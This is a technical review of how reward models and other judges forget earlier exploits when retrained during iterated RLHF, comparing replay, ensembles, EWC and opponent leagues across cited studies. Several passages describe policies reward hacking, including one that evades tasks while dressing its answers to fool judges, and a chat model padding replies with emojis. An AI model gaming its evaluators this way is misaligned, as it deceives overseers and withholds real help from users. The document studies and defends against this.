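# Replay buffers, past-judge ensembles and opponent leagues against forgetting in judge training

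## Why judges are retrained and how they forget

In machine learning, a judge is a model that scores or ranks the outputs of another model, called the policy. Reward models, verifiers, critics and discriminators are all kinds of judge. Developers use judges when no program can check an answer directly, for instance when deciding whether advice is sound or a reply would do harm. During training, the policy writes many answers, the judge scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

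A common kind for language models is the preference reward model. To build one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and have people, or a stronger model, mark the better answer in each pair. The judge reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Training fits these numbers to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

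P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

When A is the better answer, the loss on the pair is −log P(A beats B). If the judge scores A two points above B, it gives A an 88% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores A two points below B, it gives A a 12% chance, and the loss is 2.13. The more probability the judge gives to the worse answer, the more the pair changes the judge's weights. A pair that the judge already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore barely changes them. A pair that is missing from the training data does not change them at all, and forgetting starts with such pairs.

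A judge learns from a finite set of comparisons, so it only approximates the standard its makers had in mind. An exploit is an output, or a family of outputs, that the judge scores highly even though it is bad by that standard. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) mentions response length, markdown formatting and emojis as typical examples. The policy can learn exploits without any intention to cheat, because training makes high-scoring outputs more frequent regardless of why they scored well.

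A generative adversarial network (GAN) involves a similar contest with images. A generator learns to produce fakes that a discriminator scores highly, while the discriminator learns to tell them from real pictures. Training updates the discriminator, which acts as a judge, at every step, so GANs provide useful evidence of how repeated retraining affects a judge.

### What happens when the judge stays fixed

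When a policy trains against a frozen judge for as long as the score goes up, its outputs drift away from the answers the judge learned on and towards answers the judge overrates. This drift is the drawback of training the judge only once, which takes the least compute.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, measured how far this goes in general instruction-following, a setting fairly close to judging values. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold judge, whose verdicts stood in for the true standard. The researchers trained smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 examples that the gold judge had scored from 0 to 9. They then froze each small judge, trained policies against it for up to 1,200 steps, and had both judges score the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

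With judges that returned a score directly, most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, but the gold judge's scores for the same policies peaked and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point, a standard safeguard, did not prevent it either.

Judges that wrote out their reasoning before scoring seemed to do much better. The gold judge's scores kept climbing, slowly at first and then steeply after some 700 to 1,000 steps, but a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B had stopped doing what users asked. In the 100-odd outputs the researchers inspected, it consistently evaded the task and surrounded the evasion with text that made it look correct to a judge. The gold judge kept approving these outputs even after the researchers tried several times to warn it about the pattern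 in its instructions. The outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, which judges the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark by comparing each answer with one from a baseline model. This small policy scored 89.6% there, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3.

That result has limits. Policies built on two other base models did worse on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from the same company, so they may share more blind spots than unrelated models would. Even so, an exploit found against one frozen judge can work on judges the policy never trained against, which makes a second judge a weaker check than it seems.

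Two studies directly compared a frozen judge with one that kept training. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this in mathematics, where solutions can be checked against an answer key. Its judge, a model of 1.5 billion parameters, reads a problem, a reference answer and the policy's solution, and estimates whether the solution is correct. In one set of runs, the judge was frozen. In the other, every training step also updated the judge on pairs made of a correct solution from the current policy and a corrupted version of that solution. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 38.50% on five benchmarks before training, 24.80% after training against the frozen judge, and 42.69% after training against the updated one. In the runs with a Qwen model, the frozen judge's average reward rose sharply to nearly 1.0 around step 120, just as accuracy on a mathematics test collapsed. The updated judge's rewards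 stayed near 0.5.

This setup differs greatly from training a judge of values, because the answer key selected the correct solutions for every update. A policy trained on the key alone, with no learned judge, already reached 42.19%, so the updates mostly undid harm the frozen judge had caused.

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, also compared co-trained and frozen judges on open-ended tasks. Their system combines a challenger that writes tasks, a solver that answers them (the policy, in the terms used here), and an 8-billion-parameter judge trained with a Bradley–Terry loss. No one labels the answers, so the system ranks each of the judge's training pairs by how the answers were produced. It treats the solver's answer as better than the challenger's own attempt, and an answer assembled from separately solved subtasks as better than one written in a single pass. Ten rounds of training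 from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gave an average of 54.38 on benchmarks with checkable answers with a co-trained judge, against 52.72 with a frozen one. On open-ended benchmarks, the averages were 20.81 and 16.37. The two versions scored about the same for the first three rounds, after which the frozen-judge version plateaued. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, co-training again gave higher averages, at 52.62 against 52.06 on checkable benchmarks and 22.33 against 19.58 on open-ended ones.

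In these runs, the policy trained against a frozen judge plateaued but did not collapse. Chu and colleagues think the policy had reached the limit of the judge's ability, so the judge's scores no longer separated good answers from bad ones. *HPSv3++* (2026), a study of judges for image generators, reports a similar symptom: the standard deviation of a fixed judge's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during reinforcement learning. Part of that drop may be justified, since the images were also growing more alike.

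J-Zero's larger gains are on open-ended tasks, measured by benchmarks that use language models as judges. The evasive policy of Liu and colleagues beat a benchmark of this kind, so the gains on checkable answers are safer evidence. Those gains are small, at 1.66 points with the larger judge and 0.56 with the smaller.

The comparisons favour retraining but do not show that it is enough. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other can settle on a new exploit that is only better hidden. Huang and colleagues also call full retraining of the reward model at every iteration computationally prohibitive. This pushes developers towards short updates on the policy's most recent outputs, which can make a judge forget what it learned earlier.

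### Three rounds with three exploits

A round is one cycle of sampling from the policy, retraining the judge and training the policy against the new judge. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) formalises how the judge and policy depend on each other in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judge minimises its loss on data that the policy generated, and the policy maximises the judge's score. Some systems link the two more closely. *ARCO* (2026), a method for training agents on tasks with many steps, updates the policy and its evaluator on the same fresh batch of attempts, so that the evaluator keeps up with the policy's changing failures.

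In an invented example, a policy first learns to pad its answers with filler. The developers collect padded answers, pair each with a concise, honest one, and retrain the judge. In the second round the policy flatters the user, and in the third it makes up citations. Each time, the developers retrain the judge only on the newest exploit. They also keep a test set for each type of exploit and record how often the judge scores the honest answer above the exploit.

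| Judge after | Padding | Flattery | False citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 95% | not yet seen | not yet seen |
| Round 2 | 70% | 94% | not yet seen |
| Round 3 | 55% | 72% | 93% |

Forgetting on an exploit family is the judge's best earlier accuracy on that family minus its current accuracy. After round 3, forgetting is 95 − 55 = 40 points for padding and 94 − 72 = 22 points for flattery. Mean accuracy over the three families is (55 + 72 + 93) / 3 = 73.3%, only 23.3 points above the 50% expected from random guessing.

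Coverage is the share of all exploit families seen so far that the current judge still catches at or above a stated accuracy. At a threshold of 90%, the round-3 judge covers one family in three. At 70% it would cover two, so a coverage figure means little without its threshold. If the developers had tested each judge only on the exploit it had just learned, they would have seen accuracies of 95%, 94% and 93%, which would not have revealed a problem.

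When the policy trains against the round-3 judge, false citations beat an honest answer only 7% of the time, so training removes them. Padding wins 45% of the time, up from 5% after round 1. Although it still loses slightly more often than it wins, the policy can learn to pad on the prompts where padding wins. A few long-winded samples that happen to score well are enough to start this, even if the policy remembers nothing from round 1. This return to an old exploit once the judge no longer reliably penalizes it is called cycling. If the developers retrain the judge on padding alone in round 4, flattery or false citations may become the next weak spot, and the cycle can continue indefinitely even though each repair appears to work.

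A judge can forget without causing cycling. It may lose its ability to detect padding, for example, but this has no consequence if the policy never returns to padding. Researchers can measure forgetting with only the old test sets, but they have to keep training the policy to observe cycling.

*Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs* (Thanh-Tung and Tran, 2018) shows the whole sequence in a small experiment. The real data were points in eight clusters around a circle, and the generator was trained to imitate them. It put nearly all its fakes in one small region. The discriminator gave that region low scores and other regions higher ones, so the fakes moved, and the discriminator's scores then shifted in response. By step 3,500, the discriminator scored fakes from step 3,000 as real. The generator kept moving around the circle without settling. Classifying points on a plane is very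 different from judging values, but the mechanism doesn't depend on what the judge is scoring.

### Overwriting and omission

A judge can lose an old exploit in two ways, and the difference decides which remedies have a chance.

One way a judge forgets is through overwriting. The developers continue training from the previous judge's weights, and gradients from the new data change weights that the old skill depended on. Suppose that after round 1, some of the judge's weights lower the score of long answers. If the honest answers in the flattery data happen to be longer than the flattering ones, training on that data pushes those weights the other way, with no padded answers in the data to counteract the change.

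The other is omission, where the developers discard the old weights and train a fresh judge from a general starting model, using only the latest comparisons. This judge has nothing to overwrite because it never learned about padding. Any accuracy it has on padded answers comes from the starting model or carries over by luck from the new data. Either process could have produced the figures in the invented table.

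Thanh-Tung and Tran give two closely related reasons why discriminators forget. An update uses no information from earlier fakes, and new knowledge overwrites old knowledge when the current task is very different from earlier ones. In an ordinary GAN, both happen at once.

Overwriting can be severe when new data are scarce. *FLoRA* (2025) takes a robot-control agent's reward model for closing a drawer and fine-tunes it on a small set of preferences about how the agent should move. Afterwards, the reward model gave high reward only in a narrow region of the states and actions it had previously scored sensibly, and a policy trained on it learned to avoid the left side of the drawer. The paper calls this catastrophic reward forgetting.

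Other measurements show milder forgetting. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) examined direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate judge, so that the model's own probabilities imply a reward for each answer. Training for helpfulness after harmlessness cut the margin by which the model preferred harmless answers by about a quarter, from 0.925 to 0.707. Accuracy on the earlier objective stayed above the neutral baseline in the two cases reported, at 61.4% and 55.4%. These objectives are close to values, but the model being trained is a policy that also serves as its own judge.

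Some judges seem to forget very little, at least on general benchmarks. Chu and colleagues trained their judge from its previous weights in every round and showed it only the latest pairs, which risks overwriting what it had learned. Yet over ten rounds its average accuracy on RM-Bench, a public test of reward models, rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. Accuracy fell only on the easy pairs, by 0.74 points. The updates were small, at eight steps of 64 pairs per round. Hong and colleagues likewise found that their judge's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed around 89.7% throughout training. These results are encouraging about general competence, but they don't measure forgetting in the sense defined above, because neither benchmark consists of exploits that the judge had caught in an earlier round.

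*HPSv3++* comes closer to a before-and-after test. The researchers expected that plain fine-tuning on images from a newer generator might cause forgetting, so they removed the part of each update that conflicted with the gradient on older data. Accuracy on the old test set fell only from 77.6% to 76.5%, while accuracy on two new test sets rose from 67.2% to 74.7% and from 67.4% to 79.8%. But they did not run plain fine-tuning for comparison, so it is unclear how much forgetting the technique prevented. The technique also required access to about 285,000 old comparison pairs during training.

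### Four remedies and what they cost

Researchers have tried four main ways to keep a judge from forgetting how to catch old exploits. A replay buffer stores examples from earlier rounds and mixes them into the judge's current training data. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the judge's weights during training, with larger penalties for weights that mattered more for earlier data. A past-judge ensemble keeps judges saved from several rounds and combines their scores by taking the mean, the minimum or a weighted mixture. An opponent pool, or league, keeps past policies so that the judge can train against them as well as the latest one. This is related to fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of its opponent's past strategies.

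EWC can help only against overwriting. Its penalty ties the new judge's weights to the old judge's, and a judge that starts afresh has no old weights to protect. Replay also works against omission, because it puts the old comparisons back in the training data whatever weights the judge starts from. Even a little replay can help in a simple setting. In a one-dimensional GAN, Thanh-Tung and Tran found that the two players oscillated when the discriminator's only fake example was the current one. Adding a single old fake from the other side of the real data point largely stopped the oscillation. A league also returns old behaviour to the training data, by generating it again. An ensemble avoids both causes as long as the saved judges are left unchanged, but its combined score may not reflect the judgement of the one member that still recognises padding.

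Each remedy can require more labels, judge training, scoring during policy training or storage, and it can slow the learning of new exploits. The added scoring is easy to underestimate. Liu and colleagues used four machines with eight GPUs each to train the policy, and four more only to run the reasoning judge. A full run took about 120 hours, so scoring used roughly 3,840 GPU-hours. Based on the times they report, training such a judge took between about 800 and 1,500 GPU-hours. An ensemble of five such judges would need twenty scoring machines to keep the same pace. Replay adds no scoring, but it adds to judge training because every old pair in a batch either lengthens the training or displaces a new pair.

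Text comparisons take little storage, while a saved judge of 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. For images, the harder problem is how many examples are enough. Thanh-Tung and Tran object to storing old fakes because the number of samples needed to capture a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension. Slower learning is the hardest drawback to notice, because the judge still does well on the old test sets. If the judge in the invented example had stayed at 95% on padding but reached only 75% on false citations, it would have avoided forgetting the old flaw at the expense of learning the new one.

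Labeling is the cost that matters most for a judge of values. Fresh outputs from a league need new labels, whereas a replay buffer reuses old ones. In mathematics, reusing labels adds almost no cost because the answer key does not change. A judge of values often has no answer key. Its labels record what some annotator or model believed at the time, so a store of old labels preserves old mistakes along with old knowledge. In the J-Zero experiments, Chu and colleagues showed their first-round pairs to an outside judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which agreed with only 21.1% of the labels that ranked an answer assembled from subtasks above a direct one. Agreement passed 50% from the fourth round and later reached 70 to 80%. Their system trained on the latest pairs, so it stopped using the early ones. A replay buffer would have kept them, and if the outside judge was right, nearly four in five of those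 first-round labels would have trained every later judge on the wrong order.

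## Iterated RLHF: keeping old comparisons or old reward models

Developers who want to keep old coverage can save either the comparisons that earlier judges learned from or the judges themselves. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested both in one set-up in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, which allows a fairly direct comparison of replay with past-judge ensembles. Iterated RLHF repeats RLHF over several rounds. Overoptimisation is the failure already seen with frozen judges, where the judge's scores keep rising while true quality falls.

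The policies learned to follow instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark with 52,000 prompts. The answers are open-ended, so the task is closer to judging values than mathematics is. The models are very small by current standards. The policy has 410 million parameters and most of the judges have 70 million, though some runs used judges of 160 million. A fixed reward model of 7 billion parameters served as the gold judge, so the labels followed the same standard in every round, which is rarely true of labels from human annotators.

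### The training loop

Each of the four rounds had five steps:

1. The policy from the previous round writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts. In round 1, this is the starting policy, which has only learned to imitate example answers.
2. The gold judge marks the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers assemble a training set from the new comparisons and, under some rules, from older ones. A new judge trains on it for five epochs (full passes through the data) with the Bradley–Terry loss.
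4. The researchers either use the new judge alone or combine it with the judges from earlier rounds.
5. The policy trains against the resulting score for 6,000 steps of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Every new judge starts from the same base model with a new, randomly initialized output layer. Because no judge inherits weights from the previous one, a judge can "forget" only if earlier comparisons are left out of its training data. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about elastic weight consolidation.

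To compare the data rules, Wolf and colleagues also restarted the policy from the same starting point in every round. At every 300 steps, they had the gold judge score the policy's answers to 2,000 held-out prompts and measured how far the policy had moved from that starting point. Their measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages a log ratio of probabilities over the answers y that the current policy π writes:

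KL = E[log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)]

Here π₀ is the starting policy, and the unit is the nat. An unchanged policy is at 0 nats. The training objective subtracted 0.0001 times this log ratio from the judge's score, so a policy at 200 nats lost only about 0.02 points of reward on average. This penalty barely limited how far the policies could drift, which made it easier for exploits to appear.

The researchers ran most settings with eight random seeds. They ran only four for the setting that used just the latest comparisons and the latest judge, because they were short of computing power. That setting is the baseline without memory, so every estimate of what memory adds depends on the least certain result in the set.

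### Keeping old comparisons

Let N_k be the 1,000 comparisons collected in round k, and D_k the set on which the round-k judge trains. Wolf and colleagues compared three rules:

- Latest only: D_k = N_k
- Concatenation: D_k = N_1 ∪ N_2 ∪ … ∪ N_k
- Constant-size sample: D_k = S_1 ∪ S_2 ∪ … ∪ S_k, where S_i is a random sample of 1,000/k comparisons from N_i

In round 4, the judge trains on 1,000 new comparisons, on all 4,000 comparisons from the four rounds, or on 250 from each round. The second option, concatenation, is replay that keeps every comparison. The third, the constant-size sample, is replay with a fixed number of comparisons, and it draws old ones at random instead of selecting the most useful. Wolf and colleagues also considered generating fresh answers from all past policies, as a league would, but dismissed this as equivalent to reusing the old comparisons and more expensive.

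By round 4, all three rules had greatly improved on round 1. The round-1 policies' gold scores fell below zero beyond about 200 nats, while the round-4 policies' scores stayed positive at the same distances. Concatenation gave the highest gold scores, and its lead was clearest between 50 and 200 nats. The constant-size sample came second, only slightly ahead of using the latest comparisons alone. This ranking was already visible in round 2.

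For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four whichever rule the researchers used. This fits an earlier theoretical argument by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who predicted in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that iterated RLHF would reduce extremal Goodhart but leave regressional Goodhart. Both names come from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. In the extremal kind, the policy reaches answers unlike any the judge has trained on, and the judge's scores for them are badly wrong. New comparisons of such answers can fix this. In the regressional kind, the judge makes small random errors everywhere, so choosing the highest-scoring answers also selects those it happened to overrate. Some of that error remains however often developers retrain the judge. Wolf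 and colleagues did not test whether this explains their plateau.

Concatenation gives the judge more data as well as keeping its old comparisons, so the ranking alone doesn't show that judges need old comparisons to avoid forgetting. In round 4, the concatenation judge trained on four times as many comparisons as the latest-only judge. With five epochs and batches of 32, it made 625 weight updates instead of about 156. Wolf and colleagues attribute the ranking to the amount of data, citing Gao and colleagues' finding that larger training sets reduce overoptimisation. The experiment did not include a judge trained on 4,000 new comparisons in round 4, which would have separated the two explanations.

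The constant-size sample comes closest to isolating the effect of keeping old comparisons, and it did only slightly better than the latest-only rule. This test is somewhat biased against keeping old data, because the sample left out 750 of the 1,000 new comparisons in round 4 to make room for old ones. Since it still did better, the old comparisons were at least as useful as the new ones they replaced. Avoiding repeated prompts in the sample brought another small gain, between 100 and 250 nats. These differences are all much smaller than the gap between round 1 and round 4, so in this setting collecting new comparisons mattered far more than keeping old ones.

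The old comparisons may also have helped because the policy went back to its starting point every round, so its first answers in round 4 resembled those in the round-1 data. The latest-only judge had trained only on answers from the round-3 policy, which had moved far from the starting point. It therefore had to score early round-4 answers that its training data did not cover. A developer who continued from the latest policy would need the old comparisons less for this purpose.

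However, continuing from the latest policy caused its own problems, because a better judge did not reliably repair a policy that had already learned to exploit a worse one. With the constant-size sample and no restart, the policies overoptimised again in round 2, and their mean gold score did not rise above zero in rounds 3 and 4. Restarted policies improved every round under the same data rule. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to long optimisation, which leaves the policy with nearly all its probability on a few kinds of answer and few alternatives to learn from. They also tried restarting from a point between the previous round's starting weights and its final weights. This improved the average from round to round, but the worst runs still failed to recover.

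The restarts also provide some indirect evidence about cycling. At the start of round 4, the policy was as able to find the round-1 exploits as it had been the first time. If the latest-only judge had lost all protection against them, the policy could have relearned them, and its gold score would probably have collapsed beyond 200 nats as before. The score stayed positive, so severe cycling seems not to have happened in these runs, though an average over 2,000 prompts could hide a milder return to old exploits.

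### What the gold scores leave out

Wolf and colleagues measured policy quality but did not test whether later judges still caught earlier exploits, so their results include no measure of forgetting or coverage. They could have run this test with little extra work by setting aside some comparisons from each round and testing every later judge on them.

They did compare the judges' scores with the gold judge's in another way. They rescaled both sets of scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two distributions. If a and a′ are scores from the judge, and g and g′ are scores from the gold judge, then

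MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(g, g′)] − 2E[k(a, g)]

where k is a function that is large when its two inputs are close together. The discrepancy grew again at high KL in every round, and fastest in round 1, so judges became less reliable as policies moved beyond the training data.

This measure ignores which answer received which score. Two judges could give the same set of scores but assign the high ones to opposite answers, and the MMD would still be near zero. A judge that had forgotten padding could therefore have a low MMD if its scores had the right distribution. The latest-only judge had a consistently low MMD in round 4, even though policies trained against it had lower gold scores than those trained with concatenation.

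Replay can preserve a contrast only if the old comparisons contain it. Both answers in each of Wolf and colleagues' pairs come from the same policy. Once a policy pads almost everything it writes, nearly every pair consists of two padded answers, and the label indicates only which is better in some other respect. Replaying such a pair in a later round cannot teach the judge that padding is bad. In the previous section's invented example, the developers avoided this by pairing each padded answer with a concise one. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* uses a similar arrangement, in which the judge compares the current policy's answers with answers from a frozen reference model. A developer who plans to rely on replay has good reason to collect pairs like these.

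### Keeping old judges

The other way to carry knowledge forward is to combine the judges. Let J_i(x, y) be the score that the judge from round i gives to answer y, and let φ_i be that judge's weights. Wolf and colleagues compared four ways to produce the score R_k that the policy maximises in round k:

- Latest judge: R_k(x, y) = J_k(x, y)
- Mean: R_k(x, y) = (J_1(x, y) + … + J_k(x, y)) / k
- Minimum: R_k(x, y) = the smallest of J_1(x, y), …, J_k(x, y)
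- Weight average: R_k is the score of a single judge with weights (φ_1 + … + φ_k) / k

All of these treat the saved judges equally. Researchers working on image discriminators have also used mixtures that give past judges unequal weights.

Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 with all three judges from the invented example. A padded answer scores −1.0 with the round-1 judge, which learned to penalise padding, and 1.5 with each of the two later judges. The padded answer's mean score is (−1.0 + 1.5 + 1.5) / 3 = 0.67, so the honest answer ranks higher. If the two later judges scored the padded answer 2.2 instead, its mean would be 1.13, and it would outrank the honest answer even though the round-1 judge still penalises padding. Using the minimum score instead of the mean ranks the honest answer higher in both cases, because the padded answer's minimum is −1.0.

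Taking the minimum score across the saved judges in effect gives each one a veto. This helps when an old judge gives a low score to an exploit that newer judges miss, but it hurts when an old judge gives a good answer a low score only because its training data included nothing similar. That becomes more likely as the policy's outputs move away from those of round 1.

The Bradley–Terry loss creates another difficulty for both rules. Adding 5 to all of a judge's scores leaves its loss unchanged, so separately trained judges can score at different levels. The minimum then tends to follow whichever judge scores lowest overall, even if its score for that answer is unreliable. Such a shift does not change how the mean ranks answers, but judges with widely spread scores have more influence on the mean. Developers can reduce both problems by rescaling each judge's scores on a shared set of answers,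 although the formulas of Wolf and colleagues use the raw scores.

Combining judges from different rounds helped little when the judges had 70 million parameters. The combination rules gave similar gold scores up to a KL divergence of about 50 nats. Averaging the judges' scores brought no significant gain over using the latest judge alone, and averaging their weights gave noticeably different results from the ensemble only at medium divergences. All the rules did far better in round 4 than in round 1, but so did the latest judge. None of them matched a single judge trained on all the comparisons.

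When the researchers increased the judges to 160 million parameters, the mean and the minimum improved more than any other method, and by round 4 both approached the gold scores of concatenation. Wolf and colleagues conclude that ensembles benefit most from capable members, possibly because an old judge is useful only if its scores make sense on outputs from policies it never trained on, and larger models usually generalise better. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both are hundreds of times smaller than the largest judges that companies train.

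The judge's capacity also mattered in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, which studied a single judge rather than an ensemble. In small simulations with a known true standard, when the judge was too simple to represent that standard, retraining was particularly likely to reinforce the errors that the policy exploited. A larger judge improved the results of ordinary retraining, so poor results with tiny judges may not apply to retraining in general.

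Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) had already studied ensembles of reward models within a single round of training, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They found that cautious ways of combining the judges' scores, together with a small KL penalty, prevented overoptimisation without reducing performance. Taking the mean had shown little benefit in that study too, which is why Wolf and colleagues added the minimum. Also in 2024, Ramé and colleagues introduced weight-averaged reward models (WARM), which merge several judges into one so that each answer needs only one score. In their tests, WARM outperformed ensembles that kept the judges separate.

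These earlier methods combined judges that had trained on the same data and differed only through chance or training settings. They were not meant to preserve old knowledge. When such judges disagree about an answer, it suggests that the data did not settle the question, so caution makes sense. Judges from successive rounds differ because they trained on outputs from different policies. If they disagree about padding, the round-1 judge may be right, and averaging its score with the others loses part of what it learned. Wolf and colleagues point to this difference in the data when they compare their results with the earlier ones, and it may explain why the weight average lost its advantage.

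Judges trained on the same data can learn the same mistakes. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied policies whose better answers also tend to contain an unwanted habit, so that a judge learns to reward both. In their main experiment, the habit was mentioning AI, which is harmless. A policy trained against a WARM judge came to mention AI in every answer, and did so faster than with the two other specialised judges they tested. Averaging can cancel errors that differ between judges, but all the merged judges had learned this one from the same comparisons. Judges from different rounds share less data, which could make them better at correcting each other, but no result from Wolf and colleagues isolates that effect.

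### What four rounds cost

All the rules need 1,000 new labels a round. They differ in how much the judge trains and how often judges score the policy's answers.

With only the latest comparisons, the four judges train on 1,000 comparisons each, or 4,000 per epoch in total. With concatenation, they train on 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 = 10,000 per epoch. Over five epochs, concatenation therefore uses 50,000 training comparisons, while keeping only the latest uses 20,000. An ensemble grows in the same way during policy training, from one judge per answer in round 1 to four in round 4. Over the four rounds, it makes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 passes for every 4 that a single judge makes.

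| Rule | New labels | Training comparisons per epoch | Judge passes per answer, summed over rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest comparisons, latest judge | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4 |
| Constant-size sample | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4 |
| Concatenation | 4,000 | 10,000 | 4 |
| Mean or minimum of all judges | 4,000 | 4,000 | 10 |
| Weight average | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

The figures for ensembles and weight averaging assume that each saved judge trained only on the comparisons from its own round. After n rounds, the cumulative totals for concatenation and the ensemble, each in its own column, are (n + 1) / 2 times those of the memoryless rule, or 2.5 times after four rounds and 5.5 times after ten.

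The same multiple can mean different amounts of added computation. If the policy writes 256 answers at a time and uses each set for four passes in batches of 32, in line with the settings that Wolf and colleagues list, it writes about 48,000 answers in 6,000 steps. Over the four rounds, the ensemble's six extra passes then add up to 288,000 scored answers. Concatenation adds 6,000 comparisons per epoch, or 60,000 extra answers to train on over five epochs. Training on an answer takes roughly three times as much computation as scoring it, so this is equivalent to scoring about 180,000 answers. The two amounts are similar here, but longer policy training would raise only the ensemble's.

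Weight averaging avoids both increases because it needs only one pass per answer and developers can store a running average instead of every old judge. With the small judges, its gold scores were about as good as the mean ensemble's, so Wolf and colleagues suggest choosing a combination rule by how much compute it needs. At 160 million parameters, however, the mean and the minimum improved the most, which weakens that advice.

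If people write the labels, the extra computation for concatenation costs much less than replacing 3,000 old comparisons with new ones, so old comparisons are worth keeping whenever their labels are still right.

### Evidence from larger models

Two papers from 2026 repeat parts of this experiment with much larger models, though neither compares the rules side by side.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides the measurement that Wolf and colleagues left out. It describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main judges, built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, predict which of two replies annotators find more engaging. This preference is subjective, so the setting is fairly close to a judge of values, though an engaging reply is not necessarily a good one. Each new judge trained on all the comparisons collected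 so far. The researchers tested four successive judges on every batch of data from late 2024. The table gives their accuracy on replies to existing conversations, with italics for batches that a judge had not yet trained on.

| Judge trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | *57.2%* | *55.8%* | *57.5%* |
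| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | *55.7%* | *55.5%* |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | *61.9%* |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The December judge shows almost no forgetting. Its accuracy on the October batch is 0.8 points below the best earlier figure, and it does better than any earlier judge on the September and November batches. At a threshold of 70%, it covers all four batches. On a second kind of data, from annotators who chatted with the characters live, accuracy was lower throughout, and the largest loss by December was 1.3 points. The low figures in italics show that a judge trained on earlier data did little better than chance on the next batch. This suggests that the batches differed, so the stable accuracy can't be explained by their being nearly identical.

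Nie and colleagues did not train any judge on the latest batch alone, so the table cannot show how much would have been lost without the old comparisons. The batches are also ordinary conversations rather than collections of exploits, so a judge could keep its average accuracy on them while losing the ability to catch a rare exploit. Noisy labels may also hide small losses. When the researchers trained the same kind of judge in a separate experiment, accuracy rose by at most 1.2 points on pairs labeled by a single annotator, but by about 4 points on pairs where three annotators agreed.

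Keeping old comparisons did not protect the system from new exploits. One version of the chat model beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time according to the judge's scores on user traffic, well above the usual range of 50 to 65%. But in a test with real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The model had also begun to use far more emojis. In response, the team adjusted the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data, and aimed to keep later win rates below 65%.

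That response fits poorly with Nie and colleagues' explanation for the lack of forgetting, which is that the guidelines stayed nearly the same throughout data collection, so old and new labels did not contradict each other. If developers discover an exploit that annotators had been rewarding, they have to change the guidelines, and some of the stored labels then reflect the abandoned standard. Concatenating the old and new data trains the next judge on both standards.

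Hahm and colleagues had a version of this problem when they tried to fix the unwanted habit described above with concatenation. Their policy had 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 ranked its answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The first round used 5,120 prompts. In each later round, they collected answers from the best policy so far to 2,560 new prompts, added the resulting comparisons to all the old ones, and trained a new judge. They then restarted the policy from its original weights, as Wolf and colleagues had done.

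The habit spread as quickly in rounds 2 and 3 as in round 1, then more slowly in round 4. The judge largely stopped rewarding it only in round 5. By then the policy's general quality was also improving more slowly, because the judge had learned to associate the habit with good answers and was now giving less weight to both.

The new comparisons were slow to help because the best policy from each round showed the habit in almost every answer. In most of the new pairs both answers had it, so the label gave the judge no reason to penalise it. These pairs only diluted the old ones, in which the answer with the habit had usually won. If each prompt supplied one comparison, the first-round data still made up a third of the training set in round 5. Training the judge on only the latest comparisons would have excluded the misleading first-round pairs from round 2 onward, but it would also have left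 few examples showing that the habit was unwanted.

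## Adversarial reward modelling: adding found exploits and retraining from scratch

Hahm and colleagues' new comparisons taught their judge little, because both answers in most pairs already had the unwanted habit. Developers can avoid this by searching for exploits and pairing each one with an ordinary answer. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) do this in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* with a method called Adv-RM. They train a separate policy to attack the judge, add the exploits it finds to the original preference data, and train a new judge on everything. The data accumulate as in Wolf and colleagues' concatenation rule, but every added pair targets a weakness of the current judge.

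### Finding exploits through disagreement

The search has to identify bad answers that the judge overrates, without a person pointing them out. Bukharin and colleagues use a second judge for this. Let R₁ be the judge under attack and R₂ the second judge, with each judge's scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their scores for an answer differ sharply, the answer is probably unlike anything in their training data.

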